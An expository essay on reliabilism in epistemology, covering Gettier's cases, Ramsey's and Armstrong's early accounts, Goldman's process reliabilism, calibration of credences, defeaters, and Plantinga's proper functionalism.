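# Reliabilism: Knowledge as the Product of Reliable, Designed or Validated Processes

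## What has to be added to a true belief

Reliabilism is a family of views in epistemology, the study of knowledge and the standards for belief. Reliabilists hold that a belief counts as knowledge, or at least as properly held, because of how it was formed. They separate good beliefs from bad ones by whether the process behind them mostly leads to the truth, as eyesight, memory and careful reasoning do and wishful thinking doesn't. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey wrote an early version in 1929, but the view became a major position only after David Armstrong, Alvin Goldman and others developed their own versions in the 1960s and 1970s. Philosophers still disagree about whether it is enough that a process works, or whether someone must also have designed it to work or found out that it does.

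A belief can be true without being knowledge. *Justified True Belief* (Verhaegh, 2025) retells a 1952 example from Norman Malcolm, a philosopher at Cornell University. Some friends are planning a walk, and one of them wants to go where there is flowing water. Another suggests a nearby gorge, saying he believes it won't be dry but has no particular reason for thinking so. They go and find a stream. Malcolm thought nobody would say the friend had known this, only that he thought so and was right. But if the friend had pointed out that it rained three days ago, and that water usually flows in the gorge for at least that long after rain, people would be inclined to say he did know. Malcolm concluded that knowing something requires having a reason for it.

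But a reason may not be enough either. *Knowing What Knowing Is* (Cambridge University Press, 2018) traces a famous puzzle to Bertrand Russell's 1948 book *Human Knowledge*. Someone looks at a clock that shows 9:12 and believes that it is 9:12. The belief is true, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Unlike the friend with the hunch, this person has an ordinary reason for the belief, since clocks are usually right. It still seems wrong to say that he knows the time.

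A representation is any state or output that presents the world as being some way, such as a belief, a gauge reading, or the label that a piece of software puts on a photograph. It is veridical when things are as it presents them, so a veridical belief is a true one. The stopped clock's reading and the resulting belief were both veridical, but that is little reason to trust the clock. A belief is justified when someone holds it properly, and most philosophers think that knowledge requires justification. Some authors use "warrant" as a synonym for "justification", but the philosopher Alvin Plantinga uses it for whatever, in sufficient amount, turns a true belief into knowledge. The obvious first proposal is that warrant in Plantinga's sense is justification.

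### Gettier's argument

In the three-page paper *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, the American philosopher Edmund Gettier (1963) refuted the definition on which a person knows something if and only if it is true, the person believes it, and the person is justified in believing it.

He began with two assumptions. The first was that a person can be justified in believing something false. The second was that if someone is justified in believing one claim, deduces another from it and believes the second claim as a result, they are justified in believing that claim too.

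In the example, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. So Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact, Smith himself will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket without knowing it. His conclusion is true, he believes it, and he has strong evidence for it. But he plainly doesn't know it, since the coins that make it true are in his own pocket, and he hasn't counted them.

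Cases like this are easy to build. Someone deduces a weaker claim from a justified but false belief, and the weaker claim happens to be true for an unrelated reason. Rewording the definition doesn't help. Roderick Chisholm had asked for "adequate evidence" instead of justification, and A. J. Ayer for "the right to be sure", but Gettier pointed out that Smith has those as well.

Someone could resist the argument by rejecting its first assumption and insisting that nobody is ever justified in believing a falsehood. Then Smith was never justified. But almost any ordinary evidence about jobs, clocks or the weather could turn out to mislead, so very little would count as justifying a belief. Most philosophers accepted the argument instead. It leaves open whether knowledge requires justification and what Smith is missing.

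According to Verhaegh, the search for conditions that turn belief into knowledge took shape in Britain in the 1940s and 1950s. Verhaegh went through nine English-language textbooks from 1899 to 1959 and found that they rarely tried to define knowledge. Many philosophers of that period thought that knowledge was not a kind of belief. In 1952 the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle could speak of "quite a vogue" for defining knowledge as true belief with reasons. Gettier suggested in a footnote that Plato may have held the definition, and people often assume that it had been the received view ever since, but reliabilists weren't rejecting two thousand years of agreement. Ramsey's note is a quarter of a century older than the definitions by Ayer and Chisholm that Gettier quoted.

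### Internalism and externalism

Internalists hold that whether a belief is justified depends only on what is in the believer's mind, or on what the believer could find there by reflecting. Malcolm's second walker, for example, can cite the recent rain and the way the gorge usually behaves, and on an internalist view these considerations justify him, since he has them in mind. The web page *David M. Armstrong* (2012) reproduces a passage in which Hilary Kornblith describes the traditional version of this view, that someone has a justification if they can give an appropriate argument for what they believe.

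Externalists hold that justification can depend on other facts as well, including facts the believer is unaware of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* illustrates this with a case from Richard Feldman. An expert bird-watcher and a novice see a bird land on a branch, and both immediately and correctly believe that it is a pink-spotted flycatcher. The expert has matched what he sees against his memory of the species, while the novice has jumped to the conclusion out of excitement. For a reliabilist, the expert is justified because that sort of matching usually identifies the right species, whether or not he could explain how he does it. Its reliability depends partly on which birds are around, since the same mental process would be right much less often in a wood full of look-alikes.

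(An internalist needn't give up at this point. The expert's memories of flycatchers are in his mind too, and the novice doesn't have them. So the case illustrates externalism without proving it.)

Armstrong introduced the word "externalist" in print in 1973, applying it to theories of knowledge. According to Kornblith, Armstrong thought that a true belief with the right connection to the world is knowledge, and that justification in the traditional sense isn't needed. In 1979 Goldman instead kept the requirement of justification and said that a justified belief is one that a reliable process has produced. Both kinds of theory are still around. Olsson (2016), in *Reliabilism*, notes that reliabilists of either kind deny that a person needs any awareness of the reliable process. He lists as one attraction that small children and animals can then know things, although they couldn't defend any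 of their beliefs.

### Ramsey's note

In *Knowledge*, a short note from 1929, Ramsey counted a belief as knowledge if it was "(i) true, (ii) certain, (iii) obtained by a reliable process". By "certain" he meant that the person fully believes it. He died in 1930, and the note was published the following year in a collection of his work, but it attracted no attention at the time.

The longer extract in Information Philosopher's *Alvin Goldman* shows that Ramsey was immediately unhappy with the word "process". Inference is a process, but calling an inference unreliable suggests that its method is fallacious, when the problem may be a false premise. Memory is also an awkward case, unless the process is the causal chain from the original event to the remembering of it. So he revised his account to require that the chain leading to the belief start from something other than beliefs, that it run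 in a way that can more or less be relied on to give true beliefs, and that any further beliefs along the way be true.

That last clause, written more than thirty years before Gettier described Smith's case, explains why Smith lacks knowledge. His reasoning is flawless, but it relies on the false belief that Jones will get the job. The stopped clock is a harder case. Perhaps the person who glances at it tacitly and falsely believes that the clock is running, or perhaps he has no belief about that and simply reads off the time. In the second case, whether he knows the time depends on whether the process counts as reading a clock, which is usually reliable, or reading a stopped clock, which isn't.

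Tang (2025), in *Ramsey's Reliabilism*, argues that Ramsey did not think anyone had to know that the process is reliable. The evidence comes from an earlier paper on degrees of belief, from 1926, in which Ramsey imagined a person who always takes yellow toadstools to be unwholesome and asked how confident it would be best for that person to be. He answered that the person's confidence should equal the proportion of yellow toadstools that are in fact unwholesome. If 80 in 100 are, the right degree of belief is 0.8. (This kind of agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies is now called calibration.) Some readers take Ramsey to mean known frequencies. Tang objects that Ramsey never mentions anyone knowing them, and would have done so if he had wanted such a strong condition. That is partly an argument from silence, but it seems right.

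Ramsey also had an argument for judging beliefs this way, which Tang reconstructs. Beliefs matter because they guide action. A chicken that refuses a certain kind of caterpillar after some unpleasant experiences believes, in its own way, that those caterpillars are poisonous, and its refusal is useful if and only if they are. So a single belief, considered on its own, deserves praise only for being true and blame only for being false. But beliefs come from habits, some of which are better than others at arriving at truths, and Ramsey says that "we judge mental habits by whether they work". When we call a belief reasonable, we give it some of the credit due to the habit that produced it.

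Ramsey counted only the usefulness a belief has because it is true, so a comforting falsehood would not qualify as reasonable. This answers the possible objection that his account makes reasonable belief a matter of convenience. His restriction also makes the argument rely heavily on truth, and the rest of the argument will be less persuasive to anyone who doubts that the point of belief is to guide action.

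### Armstrong's thermometer

Armstrong, an Australian philosopher, arrived at reliability by a different argument. If knowing something requires evidence, and one must also know that evidence, then it requires further evidence, and so on without end. Armstrong proposed that the chain can stop at beliefs that need no further reason, because a natural relation between the believer's state and the fact believed makes them knowledge.

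Causation is the obvious candidate for that relation, and Goldman proposed a theory of this kind in 1967. On such a theory, if the heat of a room causes someone to believe that the room is hot, that person knows it is. Armstrong thought causation wasn't enough. *David M. Armstrong* reproduces a book extract in which he imagines a man so deranged and oversensitive that almost any strong stimulus makes him believe there is a sound of a certain sort nearby. One day the stimulus happens to be a sound of exactly that sort. The fact has caused his belief, but he still doesn't know, because the belief is unreliable and practically anything else would have produced it. Armstrong argued that once the theory includes a reliability condition, the causal condition is redundant.

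Armstrong modeled the reliability condition on a good thermometer, whose reading matches the temperature as a matter of natural law. Similarly, he held, a belief that doesn't rest on inference is knowledge if it has properties that guarantee its truth, given the laws of nature. The stopped clock fails this test because its hands would have pointed to 9:12 whatever the time was. A guarantee is a demanding standard, and later reliabilists such as Goldman required only that the process producing a belief yield a high proportion of true beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) classes Armstrong's theory as an "indicator" theory because it concerns whether the belief is a dependable sign of the fact, whereas Goldman's concerns the psychological process behind the belief.

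### Accurate, built to be accurate, or checked

The thermometer is a better example than Armstrong needed, because "a good thermometer" can mean several things.

It can mean that the thermometer is in fact accurate. A single correct reading isn't enough, as the clock shows, because a process token, or one dated occurrence, can come out right by luck. Reliability is a tendency of a process type, a repeatable way of producing outputs, over some range of cases. It can also mean that somebody built the thermometer to be accurate, following a design that specifies how it should respond to heat and what the response is for. Or it can mean that somebody has validated the thermometer by comparing it with a standard and finding that the readings agree.

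Reliability, design and validation usually go together, so people rarely distinguish them, but an instrument can have any one without the other two. Suppose a shop sells glass tubes of coloured liquid as ornaments, with a scale painted alongside for decoration. By luck, one of them is never more than half a degree out. It is accurate, though nobody designed it to measure anything and nobody has tested it. Now suppose a medical thermometer left a careful manufacturer's factory untested and took a knock on the way to the hospital, so that it reads two degrees low. It was designed to measure temperature, but it is neither accurate nor tested. The buyer of a second ornament tests it in melting ice and in boiling water, and it reads correctly both times. Between those temperatures, where the tube widens, it is three degrees out. This ornament has passed a real test, but it is neither accurate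 over its range nor designed to be.

The ornament counts as validated here even though the test missed the fault, because the test gave the buyer real, though misleading, evidence that it works. "Validated" could instead mean "checked and also reliable", but then we couldn't ask what the checking contributes by itself.

The main schools each emphasize a different one of these properties. Process reliabilists, following Goldman, emphasize actual accuracy and hold that a belief is justified if the process that produced it yields mostly true beliefs. Plantinga and other proper functionalists also require that the believer's faculties be working as they are supposed to, according to a good design plan aimed at truth. Laurence BonJour holds that the believer needs a reason to trust the process, which usually comes from checking it. He illustrates this with Norman, an imagined clairvoyant whose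 faculty is perfect but who has no evidence that he has it.

BonJour's position raises a complication that accuracy and design don't, because a check produces evidence that not everyone has. A thermometer is equally accurate for every user, but the laboratory that tested it has the measurements, the hospital that bought it may have a certificate, and the nurse who reads it may have neither. If knowledge requires validation, it matters whether the nurse must have the evidence herself or whether it is enough that someone once tested the thermometer.

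## The view that reliability alone is enough

Process reliabilism, the most influential form of the view, is a theory of justification. In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) wanted to explain why people ordinarily count some beliefs as justified and others as unjustified. He thought the explanation was the reliability of the process that produced each belief.

Goldman claimed that reliability is enough for justification, but he didn't think that a reliably formed true belief is always knowledge. Gettier's Smith has a justified true belief on Goldman's theory too, and Goldman held that Smith lacks knowledge because his belief fails to meet some further condition.

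Goldman also required his theory to explain justification in other terms. It may mention belief, truth, causation, and probability understood as a frequency or a physical tendency, but not "good grounds", "knows" or any other expression that already appraises a belief. He compared utilitarianism, on which an action is right if it produces at least as much net happiness as any available alternative. That condition contains no moral words. Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, likens the hoped-for result to the reduction of temperature to average kinetic energy, which showed how a familiar property fits in with the rest of the world. Goldman therefore couldn't define a justified belief as one that rests on good evidence without first explaining, in neutral terms, what it is to have evidence and what makes it good.

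### Why the cause of a belief matters

Goldman began with accounts of justification that don't mention what causes a belief. On one account, a belief is justified if the person is psychologically unable to doubt it. But during the Watergate affair, he pointed out, someone might have been so dazzled by the presidency that no evidence could make them doubt Nixon, and that wouldn't have justified their trust in him. On another account, a belief is justified if it couldn't be false. Mathematical truths can't be false, so this would justify anyone who believed a complicated theorem, even if they reached it by confused reasoning. Goldman concluded that these accounts fail because they ignore why the person holds the belief.

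He then compared good and bad causes of belief. Confused reasoning, wishful thinking, emotional attachment, guesswork and hasty generalization produce unjustified beliefs, and those beliefs are false much of the time. Perception, memory, good reasoning and introspection produce justified beliefs, and most of those beliefs are true. Justification also increases with reliability. Someone who has a good look at a mountain goat from 30 yards is more justified in believing that it is one than someone who glimpses it from far away, and beliefs based on a good look are also true more often.

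Beddor finds this suggestive but notes that rivals can explain the same list. Evidentialists hold that a belief is justified when the believer's evidence supports it, and wishful thinking typically yields beliefs without such support. So the examples support the causal half of Goldman's theory better than the half about reliability. They show that it matters what a belief is based on, which evidentialists can accept.

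### From perception to inference

It won't quite do to say that a belief is justified if and only if a reliable process produced it. If a colleague has lied to someone all day, careful deduction from the colleague's statements will yield a lot of falsehoods, and the deduction isn't to blame. What good reasoning has is conditional reliability, which means that a sufficient proportion of its conclusions are true when its premises are true. The same goes for memory, which can't be expected to turn an old false belief into a true one. Goldman therefore used two clauses:

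- The base clause covers processes that take no beliefs as inputs. If such a process is reliable and a belief results directly from it, the belief is justified.
- The recursive clause covers processes that do take beliefs as inputs. If such a process is at least conditionally reliable, and the input beliefs are themselves justified, the belief that results is justified.

He added that no other beliefs are justified. The recursive clause uses the word "justified" in its condition, but this isn't circular, because one can trace the input beliefs back until only the base clause is needed. With some hesitation, he limited "process" to what goes on inside the believer's nervous system.

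Suppose Ines looks out of her window one January morning and sees snow on the ground. Her belief that there is snow comes from vision, which starts from stimulation of the eyes and not from other beliefs. Vision is reliable at this distance, so her belief is justified by the base clause. She remembers that the ground was bare the evening before and infers that it snowed overnight. The inference is conditionally reliable and the beliefs it uses are justified, so its conclusion is justified by the recursive clause. In April she still remembers that it snowed that night. When a neighbour tells her there was no snow all winter, she justifiably concludes that he is wrong, because every step leading to that conclusion was sound.

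Suppose instead that Ines never looked out of the window, and believed there was snow because she badly wanted a day off work. The rest of the example stays the same. By April she could be in exactly the same state of mind, with the same impression of remembering a snowy night, but her conclusion about the neighbour would be unjustified because its history starts with wishful thinking. This is why Goldman called his theory historical, and contrasted it with theories that consider only the believer's present state. He allowed that a person who reasons well from a bad starting point deserves some credit. But he thought knowledge requires the whole history to be sound, and he wanted a notion of justification that stays close to knowledge.

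(Long histories create a difficulty, which Goldman mentioned in a note. Suppose that each of seven steps goes right 90% of the time, independently of the others, and that the conclusion is true only if all seven do. Then it will be true about 48% of the time, and the clauses still make it justified. Goldman replied that the ordinary idea of justification took shape before anyone noticed this problem, and that someone with higher ambitions for the theory might strengthen the clauses.)

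### Beliefs without reasons

On Goldman's theory, the regress of evidence that worried Armstrong ends at processes, such as vision, that don't take beliefs as inputs. The stopping point isn't arbitrary, because these processes must also be reliable. Hunches don't start from other beliefs either, but they justify nothing because they are unreliable. Goldman held that vision can justify people's beliefs even if they can't tell that it is reliable, just as people can know something without knowing that they know it.

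The theory also allows small children and animals to have justified beliefs, even though they have no opinions about where their beliefs come from. A dog that recognizes the sound of its owner's car can be justified in expecting the owner. This result supports the theory only for readers who already think animals have justified beliefs. An internalist could say that the dog's expectation is true and useful but not justified.

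The argument from forgotten evidence is harder to resist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats a case that Goldman published in 1999. Last year Sally read in the science section of the *New York Times* that broccoli is good for people. She still believes it, but she has forgotten where she learned it and has come across no further evidence. Her belief still seems to be justified. An internalist can reply that she has some evidence left, since what she seems to remember is usually true. But suppose she had read the same story in an untrustworthy publication and forgotten that. She would have the same evidence now, but her belief would be unjustified, or at least much less justified. Since Sally's present state of mind is the same in both cases and only her past differs, the internalist has to say that she is equally justified in both, and that they differ in something other than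 justification.

Beddor adds a more theoretical attraction of the view. People want their beliefs to be both true and justified, and it would be odd if these wishes were unrelated. If justified beliefs are those that come from processes that tend to reach the truth, that explains why someone who wants true beliefs should want justified ones.

### What the percentage measures

Goldman didn't say exactly how reliable a process must be to justify a belief. He said only that it needn't be perfect, so some justified beliefs can be false, and that the ordinary notion of justification is too vague for a more precise answer. That seems fair, since ordinary words like "expensive" have no exact cutoff either.

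He also didn't commit to whether reliability is a frequency, meaning the proportion of beliefs the process actually produces that are true, or a propensity, which also takes in what it would produce in other possible circumstances. The actual frequency can be misleading. Dunn, in *Reliability for Degrees of Belief*, describes a professor who lies to every odd-numbered student who asks him a question on a given day and tells the truth to the even-numbered ones. Jane often consults him, and by luck she has always been even-numbered. All the beliefs she gets from him are true, but her way of forming them isn't reliable, because she could easily have been one place earlier in the queue.

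Treating reliability as a propensity avoids this problem, but requires specifying which possible circumstances count. Goldman imagined a world in which a benevolent demon makes most wishes come true. Wishful thinking would be reliable there, but he was unsure whether it would justify beliefs. He considered judging every process by its reliability in the actual world, but for all anyone knows, such a demon is about to start work in the actual world. In the end he suggested that our verdicts are explained by whether we believe wishful thinking is reliable, not by whether it is. This is a bigger retreat than he made it sound, because explaining why people call certain beliefs justified doesn't establish which beliefs are justified.

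Even a plain frequency can be ambiguous. Suppose a medical test is positive for 95% of people who have a condition (its sensitivity) and negative for 95% of those who don't (its specificity). A doctor gives the test to 10,000 people, 1% of whom have the condition, and believes every result. The test is positive for 95 of the 100 people who have the condition and 495 of the 9,900 who don't. She is right about 95% of the 10,000 patients, but only 95 of the 590 she believes to be ill, or about 16%, have the condition.

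If half of the 10,000 patients have the condition, she is again right about 95% of them overall. But now she gets 4,750 correct positive results and 250 mistaken ones, so she is also right about 95% of the patients she believes are ill.

On this view, whether the doctor is justified in believing that a patient with a positive result has the condition depends on how the process is described. Believing the test, whatever its result, is right 95% of the time in both groups, but believing a positive result is right 16% of the time in the first group and 95% in the second. The problem of choosing between such descriptions is known as the generality problem. A patient who tests positive needs the narrower figure. A high overall figure is also easy to achieve when the condition is rare. A doctor who ignored the test and declared everyone healthy would be right for about 99% of the patients in the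 first group.

The manufacturer can measure the test's sensitivity and specificity in a laboratory before selling it, but the doctor relies on how often a positive result is right, which depends on who takes the test.

### Degrees of belief

The doctor doesn't have to believe anything outright. When 1% of her patients have the condition, she could be 16% confident that a patient who tests positive is ill. Philosophers call this degree of belief a credence and represent it by a number from 0 to 1. A credence of 0.16 is neither true nor false, so its reliability can't be a proportion of true beliefs.

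An obvious substitute is closeness to the truth. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in 1950, is the square of the difference between a credence and 1 if the proposition is true, or 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. A credence of 0.6 scores 0.16 if the proposition is true and 0.36 if it is false, and one can average the scores of all the credences that a process produces. Without squaring, exaggerated credences can score better than credences that match the proportion of true propositions. Suppose that 70% of a group of propositions are true. Without squaring, a credence of 0.7 in each would average 0.42 and a credence of 1 would average 0.30. With squaring, the averages are 0.21 and 0.30.

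Dunn argues that the Brier score is still the wrong measure of reliability. In his example, someone who sees a blue patch in a tree has a credence of 0.95 that there is a blue jay, and 95% of the time there is. When they see a red patch, they have a credence of 0.7 that there is a cardinal, and there is one only 70% of the time, because berries and other things in trees are red too. Both credences seem entirely justified. An underconfident observer who sees the same blue patches has a credence of only 0.6 that there is a blue jay. This is clearly a worse response to the evidence than the 0.7 credence about cardinals, but its average Brier score is better, at 0.17 against 0.21.

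The trouble is that the Brier score combines two quantities. If someone has credence b in each of a group of propositions, and a fraction r of them are true, the average score is (r − b)² + r(1 − r). The first term measures calibration, or how far the credence is from the actual frequency. The second, called refinement, is low when nearly all the propositions are true or nearly all are false. For a process that produces several credences, one calculates both terms for each credence and takes a weighted average.

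| Response | Credence | Frequency of truth | Calibration term | Refinement term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue patch, blue jay | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 |
| Red patch, cardinal | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Blue patch, underconfident | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.1225 | 0.0475 | 0.17 |

Dunn identifies reliability with the calibration term alone, as Ramsey in effect did with his toadstools. Goldman considered and rejected this idea in his 1986 book *Epistemology and Cognition*. If 70% of the propositions a person has an opinion about are true, the person could become perfectly calibrated by adopting a credence of 0.7 in every one of them, but it seems wrong to call such a person perfectly reliable. Dunn replies that calibration has to hold in nearby possible situations as well as the actual one. If it is a coincidence that 70% of these propositions are true, a slightly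 different set of propositions would have had a different proportion of truths, and the credence of 0.7 wouldn't have matched it.

This deals with coincidences, but Dunn recognizes that a problem remains. Someone could have an opinion about a proposition only when they also have one about its negation, and give every such proposition a credence of 0.5. Half of the propositions must be true, so this person is perfectly calibrated in every possible situation, even though we learn nothing from their credences. Dunn accepts that they are reliable. He compares them to someone who sees a tiger charging and forms only the belief that a tiger either is or isn't coming, which is reliable but useless.

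Two methods can be equally reliable but differ in usefulness. Dunn imagines 100 patients with swollen fingers, 70 of whom have a break. One method gives every patient a 0.7 chance of a break. Another also asks about pain, and gives a 0.9 chance to the 50 patients in severe pain, 45 of whom have a break, and a 0.5 chance to the other 50, 25 of whom do. Provided these proportions aren't accidental, both methods are perfectly calibrated, but any doctor would prefer the second, whose refinement term is 0.17 instead of 0.21. Dunn says the second method has a virtue other than reliability, perhaps related to what Goldman in 1986 called power, the capacity to produce true beliefs in answer to many of the questions one wants answered. But he also grants that a doctor who had both methods would be more justified in using the second, because it takes account of more of the evidence. If so, the justification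 of a credence depends on more than calibration.

Weng Hong Tang made evidence part of his account from the start. In 2016 he proposed that a credence is justified if it matches the objective probability of the proposition given the ground it is based on, provided the person has no fuller ground that would give a different probability. Suppose half of the 100 numbered balls in an urn are white, and someone draws ball 73 and sees that it is white. If they consider only the number and settle on a credence of 0.5 that ball 73 is white, the credence matches the probability given that ground. But they have also seen the colour, which makes the probability close to 1, so their credence isn't justified.

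In *What is justified credence?* (2018), Richard Pettigrew argues that Dunn's and Tang's accounts, once tidied up, pick out the same credences. If the relevant process is forming a certain credence in a certain proposition on a certain ground, it can produce only that one credence. It is therefore well calibrated exactly when the credence matches how often the proposition is true in nearby cases in which the person has that ground, and that frequency is more or less what Tang meant by objective probability. Pettigrew objects that neither account explains why anyone should care about having justified credences. The link between justification and truth was one of the theory's attractions for outright beliefs, but it is no longer obvious for credences, since the blue-jay observer who is only 60% confident gets closer to the truth, on average, than the well-calibrated cardinal-spotter. He offers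 a third account that picks out the same credences and, he argues, explains their value.

Beddor raises a different worry, about luck. Suppose a trainee doctor sees a patient with symptoms he hasn't studied. He has no idea what they indicate, but he happens to form a credence in a certain disease that equals its objective probability given those symptoms. He seems to satisfy Tang's conditions, yet the match could be a fluke. In this respect he resembles Norman, BonJour's clairvoyant.

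### Evidence that the believer ignores

Goldman's two clauses consider only the process that actually produces a belief, and he saw that justification can't depend on that alone. In his example, Jones's parents, whom he has excellent reason to trust, tell him that he had amnesia at seven and later developed false memories of that year. They made the story up, and Jones goes on believing his memories, which are genuine. The process behind them is reliable, but he no longer seems justified in believing them. His parents' story is a defeater, a consideration that removes the justification a belief would otherwise have.

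Goldman considered requiring that Jones also be justified in believing that his memories come from a reliable process. This would have brought him close to the view that someone must have checked the process. He rejected the requirement because it uses the word "justified" in the base clause, where his own rules forbid it. Requiring a reliably formed belief about the process instead would mean that children and animals could no longer have justified beliefs. So he added a weaker condition. A belief is justified if a reliable process produced it and the person had no other reliable or conditionally reliable process available that would have led them to give the belief up. Jones fails this condition because he could have thought through what his parents told him, and he would then have stopped trusting the memories. Goldman didn't mean "available" to cover collecting new evidence, since further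 inquiry might undermine almost any belief. A person who has no evidence either way about a process therefore meets the condition without needing a reason to trust the process.

Beddor (2015), in *Process Reliabilism's Troubles with Defeat*, argues that Goldman's added condition rules out some justified beliefs and allows some unjustified ones. It does give the right result in the standard case. Consuela sees a red vase in good light and believes that it is red. A usually reliable informant tells her, mistakenly, that it is a white vase under a red lamp, and she ignores him. She could have believed him, and she would then have given up her belief, so on Goldman's condition she isn't justified in keeping it.

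But Goldman's condition gives an absurd result in the case of Harry, who is looking at a tree. Harry is unusually good at predicting what the philosopher Peter Unger, in his sceptical period in 1975, would have advised anyone to believe, and he admires that advice so much that he follows it whenever he thinks of it. He isn't thinking of it now. If he used his talent, he would correctly predict that Unger would tell him to suspend judgment about the tree, and he would do so. Because a reliable process is available that would make him give up his belief, Goldman's condition implies that he isn't justified in believing that there is a tree in front of him.

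The case of Clarence raises the opposite problem. Masha tells him that her department will be advertising a job, and he believes her. Then Victor, the head of the department, tells him that the search has been cancelled. Clarence hates Victor so deeply that no amount of reflection could bring him to believe anything Victor says. Under Goldman's condition, Clarence's belief remains justified because no process available to him would change his mind. But Victor has given him excellent evidence against the belief, and it doesn't seem that an incurable prejudice should keep it justified.

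Some reliabilists reply that defeat needs no extra condition. They argue that after her informant has spoken, Consuela is using her eyes while disregarding testimony that they are misleading her, which is an unreliable process. Beddor objects that people would ordinarily describe the process simply as vision, and that if Consuela dismisses the testimony completely, it may have no effect on what causes her belief. The redescribed process would also have to be unreliable in every case of defeat, and the reply gives no general reason to expect this. Others deny that defeat is as common as it seems, or, as *Reliabilism and Defeat* reports, that it is possible at all. They can keep the simple theory, but they have to accept that Consuela is justified in believing something she has good reason to doubt.

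Beddor now prefers to build reasons into reliabilism. On this proposal, a mental state such as a visual experience is a reason for a belief if a reliable process available to the person tends to lead from that state to the belief. A defeater is then a reason to think that the belief is false or that the original reason is no guide to its truth. The proposal correctly implies that Harry's belief that there is a tree is undefeated, because his talent yields a belief about Unger's advice, and that belief is neither a reason to think that there is no tree nor a reason to distrust his eyes.

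It also handles defeaters that are themselves defeated, which Goldman's condition doesn't. Suppose a curator tells Consuela that her informant is thinking of a different vase. Intuitively she is justified again, although she could still have used the reliable process of believing the informant. Beddor gets this result with a procedure borrowed from the philosopher John Pollock. The first stage includes all three reasons: her visual experience, the informant's testimony and the curator's. The second removes any reason that another defeats, which leaves only the curator's testimony. The third checks all three reasons again, but only a reason that survived the second stage can now defeat another. The curator's testimony still defeats the informant's, but nothing defeats the visual experience, so it is restored. Later stages change nothing.

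It is less clear that the proposal helps with Clarence. Hearing Victor say that the search is off gives Clarence a reason only if he has an available process that leads from Victor's words to a belief, and by stipulation he has none. One could ask instead what Clarence would believe if his capacity to learn from other people were working as it should, but that introduces a standard for how the capacity ought to work, and how often it produces true beliefs doesn't supply that standard.

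## The view that the process must be designed to reach the truth

Because Clarence hates Victor, his capacity to learn from other people doesn't work as it should. Proper functionalists base their theory of knowledge on this kind of standard. They hold that a belief has warrant only if the faculties that produced it are working as they should, and that faculties can produce mostly true beliefs without working properly. Alvin Plantinga, the best-known proper functionalist, argued for the view mainly from cases in which something has gone wrong inside the believer.

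### The ranger and the brain lesion

An ageing forest ranger has wind chimes outside his kitchen window, and when he hears them he believes that the wind is blowing. His hearing has deteriorated without his noticing, and he can no longer hear the chimes. He occasionally hallucinates their sound, and one day this happens while the wind is blowing. His belief is true, and it rests on the same sort of experience that gave him true beliefs for years, but he doesn't know that the wind is blowing.

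In *Proper Functionalism*, Boyce and Plantinga (2012) argue against internalism with this case, which Roderick Chisholm attributed to Alexius Meinong. The ranger's hearing is faulty, and he can't discover this by reflection, but nothing in his surroundings is out of order. The case therefore challenges a view that an internalist might draw from the usual Gettier cases, that a justified true belief is knowledge as long as nothing in the believer's surroundings is out of order.

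A reliabilist can agree about the ranger, because hallucinations are a poor guide to the wind. So Plantinga (1993), in *Warrant: The Current Debate*, used a different case against reliabilism. He imagined a rare brain lesion that always sets up the same few ways of forming beliefs. Most of them yield absurd falsehoods, but one makes the victim believe that he has a brain lesion. Sam has the lesion, and so he believes that he has one. He has noticed no symptoms, and no doctor has told him anything. The process behind this belief can't go wrong, since only people with the lesion have it, yet Sam plainly doesn't know that he has a lesion. (Plantinga reads Goldman's "justification" as a near synonym for his own "warrant". Sam's belief doesn't seem justified either, so the case is a problem for Goldman on either reading.)

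A reliabilist might object that the lesion produces mostly false beliefs, and that Sam's belief should count as unjustified along with them. Plantinga replies that Goldman can't group processes this broadly. Goldman held that a good look at a mountain goat justifies a belief better than a distant glimpse. If justification depends on the reliability of the process type, the look and the glimpse must belong to different types, and the process that leads to Sam's belief will then be a type of its own. This seems right about Goldman's theory as he stated it, though another reliabilist might find a principled way to group Sam's belief with the false ones. Plantinga himself thinks the trouble is that the process is reliable only by accident, because minds like Sam's aren't supposed to work that way.

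### What a design plan contains

That diagnosis needs an account of how a mind is supposed to work. In *Warrant and Proper Function* (1993), Plantinga describes a design plan as a set of triples of circumstance, response and purpose. When the coolant in a car reaches 200°F, the thermostat opens so that the engine doesn't overheat. When something looks red to a person in ordinary conditions, they believe it is red, and the purpose of this response is to give them true beliefs about what is in front of them.

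A design plan includes purposes, so it does more than describe what a thing does. If a refrigerator squawks whenever a screwdriver touches a certain wire, the squawk results from how the designer built it, but no triple in the plan includes the squawk because the designer had no interest in it. A design plan also leaves out most circumstances. A radio's plan, for example, doesn't specify how the radio should work after a steamroller has run over it. Plantinga groups the belief caused by the lesion with such by-products and accidents.

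The plan also covers reasons for doubt. A person whose mind is working properly will stop believing that a vase is red after hearing, as Consuela did, that a red lamp is shining on it. This provides the standard needed to judge Clarence's case. Perhaps his hatred interferes with the part of his mind that handles testimony, or perhaps hatred is supposed to make people ignore what their enemies say, for some purpose other than reaching the truth. Either way, his belief about the job loses its warrant.

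### The four conditions

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proper Functionalism* sets out Plantinga's first version of the theory as four conditions. A belief has warrant if and only if:

1. the faculties that produce it are working properly;
2. those faculties aim at true beliefs;
3. their design plan is a good one, so that beliefs formed in accordance with it, in the right surroundings, are very likely to be true;
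4. the believer is in the sort of environment for which the plan is meant.

The ranger and Sam fail the first condition. To illustrate the environment condition, Plantinga imagines a person who has just passed an annual cognitive check-up at MIT and then wakes up on a planet of Alpha Centauri, unaware of the move. Elephants there are invisible but give off radiation that makes human beings believe a trumpet is sounding nearby. An elephant wanders past, and the person forms this belief. By coincidence, somebody is playing a trumpet nearby in a soundproof booth. The person's mind is working properly and the belief is true, but they don't know that a trumpet is sounding, because their mind isn't suited to this environment.

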